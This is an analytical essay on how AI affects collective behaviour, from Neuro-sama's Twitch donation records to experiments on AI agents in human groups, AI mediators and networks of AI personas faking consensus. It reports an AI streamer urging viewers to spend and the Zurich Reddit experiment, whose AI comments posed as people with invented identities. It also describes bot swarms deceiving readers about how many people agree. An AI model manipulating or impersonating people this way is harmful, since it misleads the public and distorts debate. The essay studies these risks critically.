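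The first AI record brought in barely more money than the human one. Neuro-sama's viewers bought many more subscriptions than Hall's, but Hall's gave nearly seven times as many Bits. Hall's count of 54,380 subscriptions may also be too low, because The Verge's *Twitch’s Hype Train record smashed again by Pirate Software* reports that it covers only gifts and that he received ordinary subscriptions as well.

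Neuro-sama's channel also had help from the makers of the game Valorant, who were running a promotion that added subscriptions whenever a viewer gave away at least five. PCGamesN's *With Valorant's help, this AI VTuber just beat a massive Twitch world* reports that Valorant contributed more than 18,000 subscriptions during the record train, over a fifth of the total. Without those subscriptions, the estimated income drops to about $179,000, well below Hall's. The promotion may also have prompted some of the viewers' own gifts.

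The later records are harder to attribute to Valorant's promotion, which had ended by December 2025. The two hype trains that winter brought in roughly 40% and 50% more than Hall's. But human streamers have drawn far more subscriptions over a longer period. A GameSpot report, reposted by Robots Over Dinosaurs as *This AI VTuber Just Beat A Huge Twitch Record*, put the channel at more than 328,900 subscribers in January 2026. That number was still rising and was already the third highest in Twitch's history, but Cenat's was 1,112,947.

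None of these numbers shows how many people changed their behaviour. One enthusiast who buys 100 subscriptions for strangers adds as much to a train as 100 people who each subscribe for themselves. In the first record, more than 18,000 of the subscriptions came from a single corporate account.

### Why the fans say they pay

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, surveyed 334 of Neuro-sama's fans, interviewed 12 and analysed logs of the stream's chat. In the survey, 42% had paid for Neuro-sama at some point. Of those, 81% said they wanted to express affection for it and 77% said they wanted to support Vedal and his work. At least 58% of those who had paid must have given both reasons, so the survey doesn't show which mattered more.

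Affection alone doesn't explain who pays, since 99% of all respondents were fond of Neuro-sama but more than half had never given anything. The sample was unusually devoted because Ye and colleagues recruited largely through fan groups and offered plush toys of the character as prizes. More than half the respondents watched almost daily.

The fans knew that Neuro-sama was an AI. 72% called it a technical project by excellent developers, while 70% called it a virtual friend and 69% an "electronic daughter". One interviewee described the relationship as "the Swarm Queen and her loyal supporters". The name "Swarm" comes from a storyline in which Neuro-sama proposed to rule the world with swarms of drones, and 34% of respondents named the Swarm as the community's most important in-joke.

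The Swarm formed around Neuro-sama and took its name from something the AI said. The group's identity already includes the AI, so Neuro-sama doesn't have to pass for an ordinary member. This complicates the social identity account, which seems to predict that an openly artificial speaker would lack an insider's influence.

Conflict can strengthen a group identity. Ye and colleagues describe a birthday stream for Evil Neuro at which many viewers felt the character was getting less than its twin. Some became its protectors. One respondent said the controversy had made them "a firm member of the swarm". Across the survey, 19% of respondents attributed their loyalty to special events and streams.

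Many fans also pay for a chance to steer the stream. Ye and colleagues compared about 20 hours of Neuro-sama's ordinary streams with similar amounts from two human VTubers, Filian and Camila. Neuro-sama's viewers sent about 445 chat messages a minute, so anyone who wanted an answer had good reason to pay for a highlighted message. An AI model classified 85% of the paid messages as attempts to direct the stream, for example by asking a question. Most of the paid messages to the human VTubers were reactions to something the streamer had said or done.

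About 1.6% of the people who chatted with Neuro-sama paid for a message, compared with 1.2% and 0.8% for the two human streamers. Neuro-sama's income was also steadier. Ye and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every stream earns the same amount and approaches 1 when a single stream earns everything. The coefficient was 0.24 for Neuro-sama and 0.35 and 0.41 for the human streamers. With only two human streamers, we can't tell whether these differences come from having an AI on screen or from the particular channels.

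These logs can't explain the records, because Ye and colleagues deliberately excluded special events. In their survey, 68% of payments were linked to special occasions, so the chat analysis leaves out much of the giving.

Hu and Freeman (2026), in *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot*, studied attachment by analysing 1,891 comments on a YouTube channel where fans post clips of the streams. About 29% concerned the AI characters' personalities, their growth or their relationship with each other. Viewers often read feelings into technical faults. One found it "kind of cute" that Neuro-sama lagged while processing donations. About 9% of comments raised worries about emotional harm, and one viewer objected to the AIs "egging on" human guests to do foolish things for good content. The comments come only from people committed enough to write more than ten words under a fan clip, and they don't show who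 gave money.

### What the AI said, and what happened next

Synnistry quotes a speech from the 2025–26 subathon in which Neuro-sama, as the viewers' "general", orders them to forget about thrift. "Now is the time to spend as much money as you can," it says, before asking whether they want to be the reason their fellow troops fall. Synnistry calls this manipulative, and the speech does combine urgency, guilt and loyalty to the group. But the only source given for the quotation is this opinion piece, which includes no exact date and no figures for what viewers gave before and after. The piece is weak evidence that the speech happened as quoted, and it doesn't show whether the speech raised any money.

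According to GameSpot, Evil Neuro led the calls for a fourth record on 9 January 2026, four days after the level 126 train. Vedal came on stream and asked viewers to "give it a rest", adding that they had already given more than enough. Evil Neuro objected, "Please can we raise the timer, just a little bit?" The train ended shortly afterwards at level 72.

The viewers might have carried on if the AI's words had been decisive. They may have stopped out of respect for Vedal, but they may equally have run out of money after two record trains in under three weeks, or found the next level too expensive. Level 72 is still very high for an appeal led by an AI. The AI openly asked the crowd to spend more while its developer asked for the opposite, but we can't tell from this episode how much either request mattered.

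In two of the three successful record attempts, humans did much of the urging. According to PCGamesN, the January 2025 train started after Anny, the artist who designed Neuro-sama's appearance, joined the stream to cheer viewers on. In January 2026, Vedal was absent, and the push came from Camila, one of the human VTubers in Ye's comparison. She promised to show her feet on stream and commission a new model for Neuro-sama if viewers broke the record.

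Neuro-sama's words can clearly prompt a crowd to join in when taking part is free. Annenberg School for Communication's *What Makes an AI Livestreamer Seem Real?* describes a study by Wanyan Wu and Jessa Lingel, who examined 15 months of streams and fan discussions. When Neuro-sama asked Vedal whether he loved it, viewers filled the chat with demands that he "say it back". The one-to-one donation experiment with Claude showed that an AI can also persuade individuals to give money. Nobody has measured whether an AI's appeal to a crowd makes the crowd give more than it would have given without the appeal.

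Twitch's design probably explains why money arrives in bursts, but not why this channel holds the record. Other streamers can use the same meter, clock and badges, and most hype trains end within minutes. The size of a burst probably depends on who is watching and how much they care. TechRadar's *Twitch’s most subscribed streamer is not human* argues that the gifts are as much about taking part in the event as about supporting the streamer. That fits the bursts and the fans' shared identity, though it is a journalist's judgement rather than a measurement.

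Attachment to the character and support for Vedal have the most direct evidence, because fans themselves cited them. The January 2026 record shows that Vedal doesn't have to be present, but viewers knew their money would still go to him. The most likely explanation, given the available evidence, is that several years of attachment to the characters and their developer created a group of people willing to give, and the Hype Train gave them an occasion to do so. The AI mattered a great deal as a performer, but its specific appeals for money may have added a lot or almost nothing.

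### An experiment that would separate the causes

A developer can run several copies of an AI streamer at the same time, so a researcher could randomly divide viewers among parallel rooms, as in Music Lab. Each room would have its own copy of the AI, its own chat and its own meter, and the researcher would change one thing at a time. This would be a better test than comparing Neuro-sama with a human streamer, which could not settle the matter because the two would have different fans, histories and styles.

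| Possible cause of giving | What to change | What should happen if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's words | The AI talks about its game instead of asking for money | Viewers give less |
| Attachment to the character | An unfamiliar character makes the same appeal | Fans give less |
| Support for the developer | The money goes to a charity instead | Viewers give less |
| Fan identity | Fans share the room with strangers instead of other fans | Fans give less |
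| The platform's design | The meter, clock and public credit disappear | Viewers give less |

Some of these changes affect more than one thing. For instance, some people might prefer a charity to the developer for reasons unrelated to Vedal, and an unfamiliar character might be less entertaining. A version in which a human guest reads out the AI's appeal would help show whether it matters who asks. The researcher should give everyone a small sum to keep or donate so that nobody could lose their savings, although people are more willing to give away money they have just received.

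People in one room influence one another, so each room counts as a single observation, however many viewers it holds. That makes the experiment expensive. If the rooms' takings followed a bell curve and varied as much as the income from Neuro-sama's ordinary streams, a Gini coefficient of 0.24 would imply a standard deviation of about 43% of the average. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions at the usual threshold,

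rooms needed per version ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

Detecting a 50% increase in giving would take about 12 rooms per version, but detecting a 20% increase would take about 71. A single channel that tested one version per evening would need months to detect the 20% increase, and its audience would change in the meantime.

The researcher should also test the changes together. Suppose viewers give an average of $1.00 with neither an appeal nor a meter, $1.20 with the appeal alone, $1.30 with the meter alone and $2.00 with both. The appeal then adds 20 cents when the meter is hidden and 70 cents when it is visible. An experiment that tested the AI's appeal only without a meter would miss most of its effect during a Hype Train, when viewers can see one.

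## What happens when AI joins a human group

An AI can also join a group as an ordinary member, unlike Neuro-sama, which performs for a crowd. Even if it has the same task as everyone else and no instructions to persuade anybody, it may change what the group agrees on, because people who work together adjust to one another. The size of this effect could depend on how many members are AIs, and research on minorities within human groups offers a starting point.

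### Critical mass

A convention, such as a greeting or the usual name for something, holds because everyone expects everyone else to follow it. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how large a committed minority must be to replace a convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two people saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't, then moved on to new partners. People saw only their own and their partners' choices, yet every group soon settled on a single name.

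The researchers then added confederates who always gave a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up at most 21% of the members, and all five attempts failed. On average, only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the confederates made up 25% to 31%, and most of the other members adopted the new name every time. In one case, one extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

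A simplified version of the researchers' model shows why such a small increase can matter. Suppose that each person remembers the names their last 12 partners used and gives the more common one, tossing a coin if there is a tie. If 20% of a large group always give the new name, anyone else has about a 1% chance of switching to it, because people rarely meet enough partners who use it. If 25% always give it, the chance is about 3%. People who switch also give the new name to their own partners, which makes further switches more likely. With a committed 20%, this growth stalls when about 2% of the others have switched, but with 25% it continues until nearly everyone has switched. Centola and colleagues calculated that the tipping point in a large group would be 24.3%.

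They also warn that the 25% figure is not universal. In their model, people with longer memories are harder to tip. Their participants had no reason beyond the money to care about a name, whereas people outside the laboratory are often attached to their conventions. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites later experiments by Andreoni and colleagues, who found that measurable features of a population can predict its tipping point.

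Groups made up only of LLMs also have tipping points, but these tipping points vary far more. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had copies of one model play a similar game with letters of the alphabet. Groups of 24 settled on a shared letter, usually within 15 rounds. The share of committed agents needed to overturn it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. In one case, the group abandoned its letter without any committed agents.

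The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the reason for the wide range may still apply. Agents with no history chose the letters Q and M about equally often, but they reacted unevenly to failure. After two failed rounds in which it had tried each letter once, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 85% of the time if the rounds had come in one order. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this accumulated until M usually won. A developer who tested agents one at a time, without any history, would have found no preference.

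### Agents among people

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how people and AI agents form a convention together. Each group had 24 members and played 40 rounds. In every round, the software paired the members at random and showed all of them the same tangram, an abstract shape made of seven flat pieces. Each member wrote a one-sentence description of it, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. Higher scores meant more pay.

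The human participants came from Chinese universities and wrote in English. They knew that any partner might be an AI, but not whether their group included one. The AI agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model, with instructions to earn as many points as possible.

The table shows the average similarity between members' final descriptions, where 1 means identical. The last two columns follow from the number of people and agents in each group.

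| AI share | People | Agents | Final agreement | Pairs with one person and one agent | Pairs with two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 | 0% | 0% |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 | 23% | 1% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 | 46% | 10% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 | 52% | 24% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 | 39% | 55% |

Agreement was 8% higher with three agents than with none. It was 23% lower with eight agents and 14.5% lower with twelve, but it recovered with eighteen.

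The group with three agents and the group with eighteen reached similar levels of agreement, but on very different descriptions. The group with three agents, where people were the majority, compared the shape to something familiar, and its lasting vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit". The group with eighteen agents listed parts, with words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". An AI model rated how much each description relied on a comparison with something real, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.80 in the group with three agents and 0.05 in the group with eighteen.

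Chen and colleagues also traced who had first used the words and ideas that survived. On their scale, 50% means that agents contributed in proportion to their numbers. When agents made up a third of the group, they scored 61% for words, but their score for ideas works out at only about 36%. Their way of seeing the shape caught on when they made up more of the group, and at three-quarters they scored 100% for ideas.

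### Why people moved towards the agents

The agents were copies of one model, so they began with similar descriptions, while the people began with varied ones. The agents then changed little from round to round. People adapted more, especially in the first 20 rounds. When agents made up at least a third of the group, people moved further towards the agents' starting point than the agents moved towards the people's. With only three agents the reverse seemed to happen, though three are too few to be sure. Stubborn people have a similar advantage in the opinion-averaging model.

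Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the instructions in groups with eight agents. Telling agents to keep their own wording reduced agreement by a further 9.6%, but more than doubled their influence on ideas relative to their influence on words. Telling agents to imitate their partners did not reliably change agreement, but reduced their relative influence on ideas by 43%.

A weaker model with about a quarter as many parameters disrupted the group much less. Agreement was 0.73 with the weaker model, slightly above the all-human group, compared with 0.53 with the stronger one. The researchers suggest that the weaker model could not keep its descriptions consistent, so the people had no steady target to move towards and converged among themselves. If they are right, a software upgrade could change how a mixed group behaves even if its members stay the same.

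The study's main weakness is that each condition had only one group. As in Music Lab, similar groups might have reached different outcomes by chance, and the statistical tests wrongly treat each member as a separate observation. The results therefore can't establish that disruption begins at 33% or that agents take over at 75%.

The measure of agreement also overstates how fully people came to agree with the agents. With eighteen agents, more than half of all pairs contained two agents and only 5% contained two people, so much of the recovery came from agents matching each other. The dip in the middle is also partly arithmetic. If people agreed among themselves and agents did too, but the two groups differed, average agreement would be lowest where mixed pairs were most common.

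*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that people and agents struggle to agree, since it covers many separate pairs. One partner described a tangram and the other tried to pick it out of a grid. Over 50 turns, human pairs improved from 81% to 93% correct, and pairs of GPT-5 agents improved from 56% to 99%. Mixed pairs began at 54% and reached only about 70%. Human pairs mostly used comparisons such as "the ice skater", while the agents mostly gave long geometric descriptions.

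Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use comparisons and shorten its descriptions over time. Its messages became as short as people's, but mixed pairs still made more mistakes than human pairs. The difficulty therefore seems to involve more than style, perhaps because people and models interpret the same shape differently.

### How far a shape resembles a political opinion

The description game provides little evidence about whether agents could change votes. In the game, as on the escalator, the right answer was whatever the others were doing. A voter's opinion of a tax doesn't become right because strangers share it, and nobody pays voters to agree with each other. People also bring loyalties and interests to politics that few would bring to describing a tangram.

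It is more relevant to the language people use to argue. Members of a new forum have to decide what to call a policy and which complaints to take seriously. If many of the early members were copies of one model, the forum might adopt the model's terms before anyone had argued for them. A politically loaded term would probably meet more resistance than "triangle" did.

Even with triangles, people resisted somewhat. In a questionnaire after the game, they saw some of their past rounds and rated how willing they would be to adopt their partner's description. They were about half a point less willing on a 5-point scale when they thought the partner was an AI, but more willing when the description was close to what the whole group was writing. These two tendencies conflicted more as the agents' share grew, because the agents' descriptions were becoming the norm.

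People in the group with eighteen agents also agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three. This looks more like public compliance than private acceptance. But the group with eighteen agents had only six people, and they were, if anything, more willing to adopt descriptions they thought came from an AI.

### Teammates who are secretly AI

Unlike Chen's participants, the 905 people studied in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) were not warned that AI might be present. They worked in 572 groups of three, some of which included one or two AI agents under names such as Kevin and Stuart. Each group had ten minutes of text chat to rank items for surviving a winter plane crash, discuss whom a self-driving car should protect, or invent a film plot. The agents wrote casually, made occasional small errors, and either encouraged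 their teammates or challenged them.

Psychological safety is the sense that members can speak up or make mistakes without suffering for it. Compared with all-human groups, one challenging agent reduced it by about 0.7 standard deviations, and two reduced it by about 0.9. Raters who did not know which groups contained AI gave lower marks to discussions with one challenging agent and higher marks to those with one supportive agent.

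People who felt worse did not always perform worse. On the survival task, people who had worked with one challenging agent improved their own rankings more than people in all-human groups, by about 0.85 standard deviations. People who had worked with two supportive agents also improved more. There was no reliable gain on the ethical or creative task. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) also found, among 224 students, that a challenging agent did not improve film plots, though it brought more criticism into the discussion and lowered satisfaction.

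These experiments measured how groups worked, not whether the agents changed anyone's mind about self-driving cars. The tone an agent sets could still affect opinion indirectly. If a hostile teammate makes people reluctant to speak, the others will hear fewer objections and may take the silence for agreement.

Participants in Yan's experiment identified only 31% of the AI teammates and mistook 28% of the human ones for AI. The AI teammates' effects on safety and discussion quality remained after the researchers accounted for each person's ability to spot them.

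In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,572 such guesses by 786 people and found them no better than chance. Software could accurately tell agents from people by how they wrote and behaved in the chat, but people relied on signs such as quick or scripted-sounding replies, which had little to do with who was an AI. The two studies share a lead author, tasks and design, and perhaps some participants, so the second may not independently confirm the first.

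People can recognise AI teammates that haven't been told to seem human. In Jones's first experiment, 83% of those who played with GPT-5 correctly thought it was an AI. When the researchers told GPT-5 to write more like a person, 59% of its partners thought it was human.

### When an AI label matters

If people resist partners they believe are AI, labelling the AI members of a group should weaken those members' influence. Two experiments that changed only the label seem to give conflicting results on whether it does.

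*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) used a public-goods game, which sets private gain against the group's good. Each of four players received 100 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the players. A player got back only 0.375 of each token they put in, but if everyone put in everything, each player would finish the round with 150.

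Three players were people and the fourth was a simple program, which the researchers described as human to some groups and as an AI to others. The 236 participants gave almost the same amount either way. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens, with a plausible range from 3.75 fewer under the AI label to 2.95 more. This range is probably too narrow, because the analysis treated people in the same group as independent.

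*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) found a clear penalty for players labelled as AI. For ten rounds, 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. Players could see whether each opponent was labelled human or AI, but not their own label. All the players were human, so any difference in earnings between those labelled human and those labelled AI must have come from how others treated them.

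In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than those labelled human. They were part of the final deal slightly less often (83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2%), but most of the earnings gap came from the worse terms they received. When human-labelled players could make an offer to one opponent of each kind, their opening offers were 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The earnings gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds, and it was about as large when the instructions said that the AI was acting for a person.

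The public-goods game may have shown no penalty because players couldn't single out the AI. A player who gave less because of it would also have taken money from two people. In the bargaining game, players could offer the AI less and keep the difference or give it to someone else. A small sample doesn't easily explain the lack of a penalty, since players in the public-goods game typically contributed about 40 tokens. An 18% drop would have been about 7 tokens, well outside the plausible range.

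Mutzner and colleagues emphasise that players learned only the total in the pot after each round, so they could not tell who had given what. The program, which was the fourth player, always gave everything in some groups and nothing in others, and even this made no detectable difference to what people gave. If people hardly noticed what the program did, it is less surprising that its label didn't matter.

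An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing each player's contribution next to a label while keeping the common pot. If people then gave less in groups with an AI, the hidden contributions probably explain the earlier result. If they still gave the same, their inability to penalise the AI alone would matter more.

Both explanations suggest that a label will have more effect on an AI's comments than on its votes, because readers can discount a labelled comment but see only a larger number when the same AI adds a vote to a running total. However, this inference comes from games about money, not opinions, and Song's participants felt pressure to agree even though they knew the agents were AI.

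### AI as mediator

Some AI systems join a group to help it agree. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how free and equal people can reach agreement through argument.

According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the machine combines two LLMs. One reads the participants' written opinions and drafts possible group statements, and the other predicts how strongly each participant would endorse each draft. Participants then criticise the chosen statement, and the machine revises it. In the original British study, more than 56% of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

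*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) also reports that the groups were less divided afterwards. The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the statements revised after the round of criticism gave minorities more than their proportional weight. A mediator that sought only the most popular wording might have been expected to give them less.

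People can prefer a statement that is wrong, and researchers can seldom check the answer to a policy question. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a task with an answer they could check. Groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew some facts that the others did not, and each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate, so they could find the best one only by pooling what they knew. Groups often fail at such tasks because they spend their time discussing facts everybody already has.

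GPT-5 facilitated discussions in groups choosing a candidate, without knowing which candidate was best. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, or argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. Without GPT-5, 15 of 46 groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 when it wrote to the whole group and 26 of 46 when it wrote to each member privately. Having 46 groups in each version makes this much firmer evidence than a comparison of single groups.

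It is less clear why the facilitator helped. Groups that it addressed together shared more private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7. Groups whose members it addressed privately shared 1.9, an increase that could be chance, yet they did just as well. Both kinds of group were much more likely to vote unanimously. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, so part of the gain may have come from persuading one dissenter to join two members who were already right. The same push towards unanimity would do harm in a group whose majority was wrong.

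### Who chooses the wording

Córdova's facilitator influenced the discussion but left the decision to the group. The Habermas Machine writes the text that people are asked to endorse, which gives its designers more power over the result. Suppose that five people rate two draft statements from 1 to 7:

| Draft | Ratings | Average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 2, 2 | 5.0 | 2 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 | 4.6 | 4 |

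A system that picks the draft with the highest average rating would choose A, which three people love and two reject, while a system designed to leave nobody very unhappy would choose B. Either draft could truthfully be called the best common ground, and participants who saw only the winning draft would not know that the result depended on the system's selection rule.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Palomo Hernández's criticism that a system's targets, training data and method of combining opinions all contain a view of what deliberation is for. Volpe goes further and objects to optimising for consensus at all, because this may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. If Volpe is right, predicting more accurately what people will endorse would not solve the problem.

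Other systems do not produce a single agreed text. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Pol.is, which asks people to vote on one another's statements and then shows how their opinions cluster. This keeps disagreement visible and keeps people's statements in their own words, although somebody must still decide how to draw the clusters.

In Chen's description game, the agents' shared training gave them a common starting point, and the people moved towards it one partner at a time, without anyone deliberately choosing the wording. The Habermas Machine's role is more visible, since participants know that it is drafting and can object to the draft. But it also writes the revision, and people may find it easier to correct a fluent draft than to say what they would have written without it.

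As a precaution, each person could write a short statement before seeing the machine's. The Habermas Machine already collects individual opinions to write its draft, and participants could also keep their own beside the draft to judge it against. Writing an answer first nearly ended the copying in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, but judging the length of a line is much simpler than drafting a policy, so we don't know whether the same habit would protect people's wording.

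## Networks of AI personas that fake public agreement

Manufactured consensus is a false appearance of wide agreement produced by accounts or personas under common control. It depends on readers mistaking one operator's AI accounts for many unrelated people. People who use the Habermas Machine, by contrast, know that an AI is drafting for them.

Suppose a town is debating whether to close its high street to cars. On the local forum, 100 residents have commented, and 30 of them favour closure. An operator then adds 40 personas who favour it too. A reader who counts comments now sees

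apparent support = (real supporters + personas) ÷ (real commenters + personas) = 70 ÷ 140 = 50%

In a national discussion with 10,000 real commenters, the same 40 personas would raise apparent support from 30% to only 30.3%. Small forums are therefore much easier to distort than large ones.

Everything the personas say about the street can be true. One might quote accurate pollution figures while another describes a similar scheme that worked elsewhere. The personas deceive people about who is speaking and how many speakers there are, so a fact-checker who reviews each comment separately could miss the deception.

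The tactic is older than LLMs. In the McCourt School's *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, the propaganda researcher Renée DiResta explains that fake likes and shares make ordinary users think more people support a position than really do. She also describes Russian state-linked media quoting tweets by supposed journalists whom troll factories had invented. Operators once had to pay people to write comments or else post near-copies of the same text. An LLM can give each persona its own style, answer people who reply, and drop arguments that nobody takes up.

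### The argument about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science* by 22 researchers, gives the fullest account of the danger. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

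Schroeder and colleagues don't number their premises, but their argument about fake agreement needs something like the six below.

| Premise | Direct evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. One operator can run many AI personas that work together | Yes, though not for personas that adapt without human help |
| 2. Readers take the personas for real people | Yes, for single accounts and small teams |
| 3. The personas reach many real people | Weak; several documented networks reached few |
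| 4. Readers conclude that most people agree | None from real networks |
| 5. Readers move towards the apparent majority | Yes in experiments, none from real networks |
| 6. Public debate and elections suffer as a result | None |

Schroeder and colleagues are more cautious in the article than in its title. They call the harms "conditional claims" that may come true, especially on platforms that reward engagement over authenticity. They also mention trends that could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets.

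Networks of AI personas have existed since at least 2023. The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* summarises a case study in which Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts. The accounts used stolen pictures and replied to and retweeted one another. Software designed to detect machine-written text could not tell them from human accounts, but their patterns of coordination revealed them.

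This network had many machine-written personas endorsing each other, which is the core of manufactured consensus. But it mostly promoted dubious cryptocurrency and news websites, so its purpose seems to have been more ordinary. The case also provides no evidence that the personas learned from their audience.

*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that all three governments have used tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan propaganda campaigns, though it was unclear whether they were applying the same methods to the November 2026 elections to the US Congress. Asking a chatbot to plan a campaign involves far less automation than a swarm of AI personas that runs without human direction.

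### The Zurich experiment

The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from an experiment that should not have been run the way it was. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, from accounts that did not reveal they were automated. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that lead them to reconsider.

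The researchers' extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three versions of the AI, assigned to posts at random. The generic version saw only the post. The personalised version also received the poster's probable gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another LLM had inferred from the poster's Reddit history. The researchers trained the third version on comments that had won deltas, so that it would write like the community. For every post, the system drafted 16 replies, and an LLM judge chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments before they appeared.

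About 3% of human comments that replied directly to a post received a delta, compared with 18% of comments from the personalised version, 17% from the generic version and 9% from the community-style version.

Personalisation made little difference, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The version trained to sound like an insider did worst, which is more surprising because the social identity account would lead us to expect the opposite. But that version used only GPT-4o, while the other two used three different models, so the insider style may not be the cause.

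The comparison with humans is weaker than the comparison between versions, because people were not randomly assigned to posts or asked to try hard, and some of their comments were probably casual. But the researchers also compared the AI with experienced users who had earned many deltas, and the personalised version had a higher success rate than 98% of them.

A second problem is that the researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that users didn't later delete. If the AI had failed to convince the people who deleted their posts, the success rates are too high. If the three versions had about the same number of posts each, they would have won about 70 deltas in total. Even if none of the 583 missing posts would have produced a delta, the overall rate would be 70 ÷ 1,061, or 6.6%, still more than double the human rate. A delta can also be a public acknowledgement of one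 good point, so it doesn't show that the poster changed sides.

The abstract adds that users never raised the concern that AI had written the comments. This supports the second premise and fits the finding by Yan and colleagues that people could not reliably identify AI teammates. But the experiment hardly tested fake agreement, because posters nearly always met one hidden persuader in a public discussion rather than a hidden majority. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 of the AI comments, which were spread over 1,515 discussions, so nearly every discussion contained only one.

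The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the forum's users had not agreed to take part in an experiment or to let a machine infer their ethnicity and politics. Jaidka and Ahmed report that the researchers did not contact the moderators until 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and that the moderators told the public on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the principal investigator received a formal warning.

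Much of the anger was about the identities the AI had invented. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed a social, professional or personal identity in the first person, and 65% appealed to first-hand experience. One comment defending ordinary people's political judgement began with "I work in tech" and went on to describe construction workers its supposed writer had met. A researcher had reviewed the comments for harmful or unethical content, but this evidently did not keep the false identities out.

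The AI claimed authority more often, disagreed more openly and relied more on outside sources than people arguing on the same forum did. The archive doesn't record which version wrote each comment, so it can't be used to find out why the community-style version did worse.

Invented personal experience matters more in a network of personas than in a single account, because it makes the personas look like independent witnesses. For example, one might claim to be a nurse, another a landlord and a third a former addict. Without such details, personas that repeat the same opinion may look like people who read the same article.

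### How many real people the networks reached

News reports about bot networks often treat four things as one. Reach is the number of real people who saw the material, and engagement is what they did with it, such as liking, sharing or replying. Perceived consensus is what people believe others think, and changed opinion is a change in what they think themselves. A post can do well on one and badly on the rest. For example, people who share a post to mock it add to its engagement but may make other people more convinced that few agree with it.

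In August 2026 X said that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Moon (2026) reports in *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* that 200 of these accounts had allegedly focused on posting against AI data centres. The size of the whole farm does not show how much this campaign achieved.

*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) describes how Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, searched data from suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag that appeared in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. He concluded that no real people had seen the posts. X's own announcement had 3.2 million views.

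A search for one hashtag could have missed accounts that did better, and a post without likes may still have had a few readers. X did not name the accounts, so it is hard for others to check. Still, if the accounts Linvill found are typical, the campaign failed at the third premise, so we can't tell from it whether fake agreement persuades people.

In September, before the midterm elections, The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) described 16 videos in which fake celebrities, under a CNN logo, urged Americans not to vote for Democrats. Researchers who track pro-Russian bots supplied the videos and linked them to a network known as Matryoshka. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, also blamed Russia for an online campaign against congressional candidates, according to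 Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026).

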